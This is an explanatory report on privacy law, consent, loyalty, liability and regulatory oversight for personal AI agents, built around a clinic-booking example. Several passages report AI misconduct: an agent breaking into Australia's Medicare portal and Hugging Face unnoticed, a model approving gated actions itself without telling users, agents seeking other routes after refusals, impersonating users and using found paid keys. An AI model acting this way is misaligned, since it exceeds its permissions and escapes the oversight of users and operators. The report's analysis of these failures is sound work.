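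The statement is more cautious about health data and other sensitive information. Several companies have promised not to train on it, but talks are continuing, and the regulator says only that any such training must fully comply with the GDPR. The regulator also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, which implies that some other training on their data will continue.

The regulator's statement covers only training, so it does not settle whether an agent may read Sam's messages to do a task, what Sam must be told, or whether the provider may keep a file. The regulator plans to keep examining other problems with agents alongside its European counterparts. It had already said in September that it expected more cases involving agentic AI, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

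### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act is already in force, but the part on the GDPR is not.

EU governments have removed much of the original proposal to amend the GDPR. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a draft from May dropped three of the four main reforms, including one that would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an earlier draft that also appeared to drop changes to Article 22.

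EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data but aims to make AI training easier. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the result often comes at the expense of data protection. Campaigners have criticised the training provision as a blanket permission.

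The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the political groups were far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Until the two sides agree, companies have to follow the existing rules. A broad permission for AI training could later give companies a new argument about private messages, depending on its final wording and exceptions.

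### Where UK law differs

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with the same household exemption and much the same rules on controllers, minimisation and health data. The main difference for agents concerns automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant automated decisions on most legal bases, as long as they tell people and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

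The UK regulator, now called the Information Commission, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, presenting it as early thinking rather than formal guidance. It emphasised that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. It warned against setting purposes so broadly that they allow open-ended tasks, and against giving agents access to more data than they need. Its concerns included unintended inferences about people's health and the large amount of personal information that a personal assistant could collect in one place.

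### What US law covers

The United States has no general federal privacy law. A company there can usually collect and use personal data unless a specific law forbids it, whereas a controller in the EU needs a legal basis first. About twenty states have passed broad privacy laws of their own, and federal laws cover particular kinds of data. In the clinic errand, the result would be a patchwork:

| Law | What it does | Where it falls short |
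|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (federal health privacy law) | Limits how the clinic uses and shares the patient's record | It generally doesn't protect a copy that the patient gives to her own agent |
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Lets the government act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a provider breaking a privacy promise | It creates no general duty to inform Sam |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Requires data collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and treats the contents of emails and texts as sensitive | The right to deletion covers data a company collected from the person asking, but the provider got Sam's data from the user |
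| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Requires consent to collect health data, unless the company needs it for a service that the same person requested | It protects only people with a connection to Washington state |

Washington's law comes closest to treating Sam as the GDPR does. Its exception for a requested service wouldn't cover news of Sam's operation, because Sam requested nothing from the provider. Read literally, the law would require Sam's consent, but it is uncertain how a court would apply it to one sentence in a friend's inbox.

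From January 2027, California will also require companies that already use automated systems for significant decisions, including those about healthcare, to inform people and in many cases let them opt out. As in the EU, moving an appointment is unlikely to count as a significant decision.

Wiretapping laws may sometimes help Sam too. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a communication if one party agrees, so the user's permission may be enough, but California requires everyone's consent in many situations. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal court there let a lawsuit proceed in 2025 over an AI tool that listened to customer service calls, partly because Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes. That case involved live calls, though, and an agent that searches old messages may not be intercepting anything. Courts also disagree about how these laws apply to modern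 software.

### Whether a website can refuse an agent

Privacy law may allow an agent to handle the user's data, but it does not determine whether the agent may use a website that forbids agents. If a clinic banned agents from its booking page, the user's right to see her own records would not automatically give her agent a right to use that page.

In the leading US case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, claiming that Perplexity had broken this federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

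An earlier ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a site can revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that approach to AI agents before the Amazon case. In March 2026, a district court applied it and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts. A higher court put that order on hold during the appeal.

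The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the court considered who had accessed Amazon's computers:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its browser requests pages from Amazon.
2. The agent takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the site, but don't communicate directly with Amazon's servers.
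4. The law applies to people and companies that enter a computer. The agent is a tool, and on these facts it was the user who entered, with the tool's help.

The court therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law or a similar California law. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping an agent enter the site.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. Amazon sought a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

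The ruling does not establish a general rule that a user's permission is enough. It concerned a temporary order, and the case as a whole is undecided. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (civil wrongs outside contract). Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. A different technical design could also change the result.

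That last point matters for Muse and Dots because their browsers run in the provider's cloud and contact a shop's website from there. A court might still treat the user as the one who enters the site, but it could not reason that the provider's servers never contacted it.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent from its store on the evening of 20 September. The next day, it filed an amended complaint in the Perplexity case, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon told Muse users that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they accepted as customers. It also said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and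 it declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

Under such contracts, the user could have the most to lose. She agreed to the store's conditions, so the store may be able to suspend her account if her agent breaks them, even if nobody has hacked anything. The clinic could do the same, and losing access to her patient account would hurt her far more than the $25 fee.

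## What a user's permission can justify

The Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent's visits to Amazon as the user's own, but its ruling addressed who had entered a computer, not whether a user's permission makes an agent's actions morally acceptable. The user may not know what she has agreed to, the company behind the agent may have its own interests, and the agent's actions may harm people who never agreed to them.

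### Permission given in advance

People often consent to things without knowing every step. Someone who hires an accountant agrees to a purpose, a price and some limits, but doesn't need to know which files the accountant will open. Similarly, the woman who asks her agent to move her clinic appointment gives informed permission if she understands what it may read, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. If she had to approve every detail beforehand, using the agent would save her little effort.

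But an accountant and a client share many unstated expectations. An accountant who found a medical test result among the receipts would put it aside without being told. Users can't yet rely on agents to do the same, as Matt Robb learned when Muse used an "always allow" permission to give out his address. New America argues that consent means little when one prompt can set off actions across dozens of services that the user never sees. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. Agents also look for another route when a user refuses a request, so refusing one step may not prevent the result the user wanted to avoid.

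Consent is weaker still if the user can't withdraw it or if the settings are misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke its access to a folder once it had that access in a session. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but a model sometimes approved the action itself without telling the user. The companies may have fixed some of this since.

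### Approval at every step

Asking before each action gives the user the relevant facts when they decide, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Supervision also divided their attention, and eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen and often missed what it did.

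The more serious problem is that people are less likely to refuse a dangerous command after answering many prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, and partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

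Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little at stake. A 97% approval rate might also be reasonable if nearly all requests are safe. Still, other evidence suggests that people click without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, mostly because users had turned on automatic approval. Users may not notice their own lapses, according to a 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026).

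These studies mostly involve programmers or other frequent users of AI. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

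| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The advance rules did worst because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made people feel protected and so less careful, but the study can't confirm this. People who chose "never" also saw fewer prompts, so a larger share of the answers came from more permissive users.

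Requiring approval for every action worked best in this study, but participants answered only 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire. Even so, they approved about 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of those approvals may have been valid consent, since a traveller who approves $12 of insurance she didn't ask for may be glad it was suggested.

A prompt can also omit information the user needs to make a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In the clinic errand, "Invite Sam to Thursday at ten" looks harmless, but if the calendar entry contains a note about the reason for the visit, the invitation could show it to Sam.

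Fewer, better prompts therefore seem preferable to either extreme. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but that still suggests they read it. Ashley Zlatinov, who works on product policy at Anthropic, said in a webinar covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that companies should work out which high-risk areas always need consent. *Options, Not Clicks* tested reusable permissions with narrow limits, and 15 of 16 participants preferred them to ordinary prompts.

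In the errand, the user could agree beforehand to let the agent read the clinic's emails and see when she is free. The agent would then ask her to approve the $25 fee and, separately, the exact message to Sam. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of trust, so the agent's provider should not treat a long series of approvals as permission to stop asking.

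### Whether the agent should be loyal

A well-informed user may still wrongly assume that the agent works only for her. A provider that charges by the token earns more when a model writes more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could secretly make answers over ten times longer with little loss of accuracy. Its audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services for behaviour consistent with this. That doesn't prove bad intent, since a hidden instruction to give thorough answers could have the same effect. With a flat subscription, the provider instead saves money if the agent gives up early.

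*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character, which would stop providers from cheating by misreporting how a text divides into tokens. But a provider could still profit from longer answers.

Users may find steered purchases harder to detect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked these titles higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

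The buyers didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people in all the groups kept the book at similar rates, and learning about the promotion reduced the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Users may also be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short instruction to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship in 12 models, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But the instruction helps only users who suspect they are being steered, and an agent that makes the purchase itself doesn't have to persuade the user.

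Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, propose a similar duty for the companies that develop and deploy agents. The software itself could not owe the duty in any useful sense, because it has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages. The companies would have four obligations:

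- They must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

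Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is too weak, because the user can't see the options the agent rejected. Suppose the provider earns a commission from a taxi company, and the agent books a taxi without asking whether Sam can drive on the new date. The user gets to the clinic on time and has no reason to complain. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses a similar example, about an agent that buys from a more expensive seller, to show that an agent can be helpful and still disloyal.

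Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains why this might be wrong even if nobody loses money. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her judgement was not independent. Lange argues that a developer takes on a comparable duty by designing an assistant that appears to act for its user and invites them to rely on it. The developer must then remove any conflict of interest, keep it from affecting decisions, or stop the activity.

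The best-known objections predate personal agents. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a plan to impose fiduciary duties to users on companies like Facebook. They explain in a summary, *Symposium*, that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and reliance on advertising.

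Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, replies that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, so a legal duty to users would not put them in an impossible position. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, he adds that financial companies already work under fiduciary duties despite strong conflicts of interest. He answers the point about shareholders better than the one about market power, because a user who depends on a single company's agent might get honest service and still have no alternative.

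It is also unclear which company should be loyal. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that model trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all shape what an agent does. Lange answers that the duties should fall on whichever company has control, and that companies that share control should share the duties. In practice, each company might blame the others. Lange also expects developers to look for harms that users can't see, and acknowledges that this gives developers more power over users. With a personal agent, more staff or software could end up reading the user's messages in the name of protecting her.

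*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes avoiding the conflict by running agents on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, with no obligations to a platform. This would protect users more directly than a legal duty would, but someone would still have to pay for the computing and maintain the software.

Until such agents are practical, a narrow duty seems easier to defend than all of a lawyer's obligations. A company knows whether it takes commissions or reuses a customer's data, and an auditor could check. It is much harder to establish whether an agent made the best possible choice for its user. The duty would probably have to come from legislation, because providers' consumer terms generally don't make them fiduciaries (Greenwood, 2026, *Loyal Agent Evals*).

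### People who never agreed

An agent that is perfectly loyal to its user could treat everyone else badly. It might book three clinic slots to keep the user's options open, leaving fewer for other patients. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) would end the duty of loyalty where an action breaks the law, but holding spare appointments may be legal.

Sam's case is less clear. Sam chose to send messages to the user, and people have long accepted that the recipient of a letter may show it to a spouse or have a secretary open it. If every correspondent had to consent, one refusal could make an inbox unusable for an agent. Even asking for consent could reveal something private. For example, asking Sam's relatives for permission to read about Sam's operation would tell them about it.

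However, a secretary doesn't normally update a file on Sam every hour or keep it on a large company's servers. The user can give up her own privacy but has a much weaker claim to give up Sam's. She may also give up Sam's without much thought. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent read private messages that the tasks did not require. The prompt went only to the user, and nobody represented the people who had written to her. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also asks whose consent should govern effects on bystanders.

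It is more realistic to require an agent to limit its use of other people's information than to require consent from all of them. If Sam messages the user to offer a lift to an appointment, the agent could use the offer to plan for the appointment and then discard it. Using Sam's other news to build a profile or train a model would need a separate justification, and the user's convenience isn't a strong one. The case for limits is even stronger for relatives who share a calendar or a home with the user, because they can't easily avoid the agent by sending fewer messages.

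People also deserve to know when they are dealing with an agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent using its owner's login details looks like the owner to everyone else. The buyer who received "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account late at night had no way to know that Robb hadn't written it. A label such as "sent by an agent" would have given the buyer a reason to check.

Agents can burden the operators of websites and shared networks in a different way, through the number of requests they make. A user may fairly argue that her agent should be able to do whatever she could do by hand on an open website, but the agent can do it far more often. If it checks a clinic's page for cancellations every five minutes, it makes 288 visits a day. If 1,000 patients have such agents, the clinic's site receives 288,000. Patients who prefer to phone may also find that the agents have taken every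 free slot. A single user's permission can't justify this, because the clinic pays for the servers and other patients wait longer for appointments.

The hobbyists whose DN42 network an agent tried to scan were in a similar position. At a minimum, an agent should identify itself and respect published limits on automated visits. *Anumati* (2026) cites a survey of 30 agents in which the providers of only 6 explicitly stated that their crawlers obey robots.txt, the standard file in which a website sets such limits. The providers of 16 gave no clear statement.

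A website operator's wishes shouldn't always prevail. Some websites may block agents to protect their advertising income or keep out a competitor. Operators have the strongest case for refusing an agent when it uses up something scarce, such as server capacity or appointments, and a weaker case when it only helps a user compare prices.

### Who should pay for a loss

A runaway bill or a harmful disclosure can involve up to four parties besides the victim. They differ in what they could have prevented and how much they can afford:

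| Party | What it could have prevented | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| User | An open-ended task, or access that the task didn't need | Often very little |
| Deployer | Excessive access and missing limits for its staff or customers | Usually more than an individual, though a small firm may not survive a large bill |
| Provider | Endless loops, limits that fail, vague prompts and oversharing | Usually a lot, because it can spread losses across all its customers |
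| Cloud company | Late spending data and the lack of a hard cap | Usually a lot, but it often plays no part in a disclosure |

Users are arguably responsible for an agent's bill because they choose the task and benefit from it. If providers paid every bill, users would have little reason to set limits, and careful users would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. But users can't easily foresee a runaway bill when the models' own estimates of a task's cost are usually too low.

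A provider can absorb a $5,000 loss far more easily than an individual user can. If one user in 10,000 had an accident of that size each year, covering it would cost 50 cents per user a year. But a provider shouldn't have to pay just because it can afford to, since a cloud company that had to cover every mistake might demand large deposits or refuse small customers. Whoever was better able to prevent the loss should pay first, and the amount an individual can owe should be limited to what they can afford.

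This suggests that the user should pay a runaway bill up to the limit she set, and the company responsible for enforcing that limit should pay the rest. When the Codex user with a $600 monthly cap received a bill for $812.47, OpenAI would have covered the extra $212.47. A company that offers no hard cap should bear much of the excess, but if it offers one and a business turns it off after a clear warning, the business should pay. The company whose ledger agent spent about $50,000 would probably bear most of its own loss, because it gave the agent direct access to its billing databases. An employer should also pay for overspending by an agent it gives to its staff, since employees rarely control the settings.

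The DN42 bill is harder to divide, because the operator gave the agent too much access and AWS enforced no limit. AWS eventually waived about 70% of the bill, which seems fair, but the waiver depended on the company's goodwill.

If a disclosure causes harm and the user had read and approved the exact message to Sam, she should take at least part of the blame. But if she clicked "allow" on the sixtieth vague prompt of the day, she was unlikely to notice the danger, judging by Anthropic's own figures, and a provider that knows this can't reasonably use her click as a complete defence. A provider that replaces prompts with an automated check takes on more responsibility, because it decides which actions go ahead. In the study, that check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

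Sam should not bear any of the loss, because Sam did not choose the agent and had no way to stop it. The provider is usually the easiest company to identify and the most able to pay, so it could compensate Sam first and then recover a share from a deployer or careless user. Proving what happened would still be difficult. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. The provider often holds the only detailed records, so it would be fairer to make the provider show that its agent did not cause the disclosure than to make Sam prove that it did.

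## Oversight by companies and regulators

An agent's records can help someone like Sam only if somebody at the company reads them, notices what went wrong and reports it. Spending limits also need someone to choose the amount and respond to the alert. Organisations that supply or deploy agents therefore need staff and procedures as well as software. In 2026, regulators in several countries described what they expect, though much of it is advice or a reminder of existing law.

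### What an organisation needs around an agent

Suppose the clinic puts its own agent on the booking desk, where it can read the appointment book, message patients and charge fees for late changes. Two voluntary government frameworks cover most of what the clinic should have in place. In 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general, and in early 2026 it began separate work on standards for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026.

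| Safeguard | Who recommends it | What it could mean at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A named person responsible | NIST wants documented roles and executives who take responsibility for AI risks. Singapore wants people to be meaningfully accountable for agents. | The practice manager decides what the agent may do and answers for the results |
| An inventory of permissions | NIST recommends an inventory of AI systems. Singapore recommends limiting each agent's access to tools and data. | A list of every account, key and payment method the agent can use |
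| Testing before release | Both | Trial bookings with invented patients |
| An off switch | NIST wants a way to deactivate a system, and people assigned to use it | The receptionist on duty can stop the agent |
| Incident reports | NIST wants organisations to track and document errors | A record of each wrong booking, charge or message |
| Notice to those affected | NIST includes affected communities among the people to inform | A call to the patient whose details went astray |

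The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds a financial firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The firm also has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including in a crisis, so naming a responsible person would not be enough. A clinic that applied the same standard would need to give its practice manager the power to switch an agent off without first asking the supplier.

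The clinic should list what the agent can actually reach, who approved each item and when the access expires. A list of only what the clinic meant to allow can miss the permission that causes a problem. For example, the Codex agent that ran up about $453 in charges used a paid key it found in its working folder.

Tests should include failures as well as ordinary bookings. The clinic could break the payment page, fill next week's calendar or plant a request for another patient's details, and see whether the agent stops. Even if an agent makes no serious mistake in *n* independent test runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could be 1%, which would mean two serious mistakes a day at a clinic that handles 200 requests a day. Starting with a few patients a day and checking every booking would be safer.

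An off switch has to do more than stop the model, because programs the agent started may keep running and rented machines still cost money. The clinic should first revoke the agent's keys so that any programs still running can't use them. It can then shut down the software and the machines, and look for half-finished work, such as a fee for an appointment the agent never booked. If the agent works at night, someone must be able to do this at night.

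The GDPR requires organizations to report some personal data breaches to the regulator and to the people affected. If the clinic's agent sent one patient's test result to another, the clinic would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the patient whose result was sent if the risk to her was high.

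NIST developed its framework through consultation rather than experiments. No study comparable to Khan's tests of spending caps seems to have measured how much any of these procedures reduces losses. But a serious incident in Australia shows what can happen when reporting is slow.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

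This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

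The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, though most reports say 18 June. The Guardian is the source for the 22 September entry and the alert to the signals agency, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
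| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard, nine days after the email | 92 |
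| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs, after its agents had hacked the US technology company Hugging Face in July. The breach had gone undetected for 54 days, mostly because monitoring failed. OpenAI then failed to notify anyone in Australia for another 29 days while it investigated. The company later said it had wanted to give a detailed account once it had finished, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

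Meanwhile, Services Australia was running a portal with a security flaw it did not know about, which anyone else who found it could have used. The agency had no reason to examine its records for June, and had not yet been able to check OpenAI's conclusion that the agent saw no patient records. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If the agent had taken patient files, the patients would not have known during those weeks.

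The government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. An organisation that deploys agents should know in advance whom to call at the services its agents use, and those services need someone who can recognise an urgent warning.

Data breach laws may not require a company to give notice in a case like this. The GDPR's deadline is 72 hours, about a tenth of OpenAI's 29 days, but it applies to breaches of personal data and falls on the controller. Australia's privacy law likewise puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information. Here that organisation was the victim, and the agent apparently took no personal information. A separate rule for AI incidents would have to cover a company whose agent breaks into somebody else's system, whatever data the agent finds there.

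On 4 September, before the Medicare breach became public, House of Commons science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the UK's AI minister which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests dating back to November 2025. The company has also added monitoring so that staff can stop training at once if a model misuses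 the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI made these changes to how it works itself and can reverse them. A legal duty would be harder to drop, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, so it has not had to do so there. The Australian government set up a task force after the breach and plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

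### Four UK regulators and one kind of product

The UK has no law written specifically for personal agents, so several regulators share the work. On 30 October 2026, four of them published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the body in which they coordinate. They set out how existing law applies to personal agents in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Each can impose large fines under the laws it enforces:

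| Regulator | What it covers | A possible problem with a personal agent | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | Unfair terms about who pays for the agent's mistakes | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| FCA | Financial services | Arranging a loan without authorisation | No fixed limit |
| Information Commission (ICO) | Personal data | Keeping a file on Sam without a legal basis | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
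| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | Passing illegal content to other users | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The regulators' main point was that a company cannot escape its duties because its software makes its own choices. Richard Nevinson of the ICO had made the same point on 8 October, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. This is evidence that talks with a regulator can have results, but the ICO's work on agents was only beginning.

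On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about their work and what they expected of companies, in a letter that the DRCF (2026) published. They acknowledged that some companies had approached them early and constructively, but added that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes the passage in *Latest Agentic Score*.

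Early contact with regulators matters because an agent's default settings are easier to change before launch. If a regulator first sees an agent when the public does, millions of people may have connected their inboxes before the regulator can object. Talking to only one regulator can also leave problems unaddressed before launch. For example, the ICO might be satisfied with how an agent protects bank details while the FCA has yet to consider whether the agent needs authorisation to move money.

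Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, praised the regulators but criticised ministers for having no published position on agents that use public services. An agent's mistake in booking a clinic appointment can waste a slot or a fee, but a mistake in a benefits claim could leave its user without income. The rules for online shopping may not offer a good remedy for that.

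### Muse's UK launch

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said the ICO had explained Meta's legal responsibilities to the company beforehand. These include making sure that "users and the wider public" can meaningfully understand and control how Muse uses their data. Arnold did not explain how people who have never opened Muse could exercise that control.

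Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and users' feedback as Muse develops. This could reveal patterns that no single user would notice, such as how often the agent sends an address to the wrong person. The scheme's value depends on what Meta must report and how soon, which Arnold did not specify. Arnold said that Meta is responsible for making sure Muse complies with the law, but did not say that it does.

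The CMA seems to have achieved a more concrete result. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the regulator before the launch. The headline calls the changes "required", but the article describes talks rather than a formal order. The CMA did not say which clauses changed, so users can't tell whether the new terms protect them from problems such as paying for a purchase they never approved.

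### The FCA's approach

The FCA published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on the day Muse launched. It warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from financial regulation, because regulation depends on what the agent does. Payment services, financial advice, credit broking and financial promotions can all require authorisation, and a product may come to need it as the company adds features.

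In the clinic errand, paying the $25 fee with the user's own card might not make the agent's provider a regulated business. If the agent found her a loan for a larger medical bill, the provider would be much more likely to need authorisation. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. This warning has more force than a voluntary framework because offering a regulated service in the UK without authorisation can be a crime.

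Regulated firms also have to prepare for customers who send an agent in their place. Albu lists what the FCA wants a bank to work out:

- how it can tell that it is dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do
- whether it should accept a payment from the agent, and who is liable if it does
- how the customer can get help when something goes wrong

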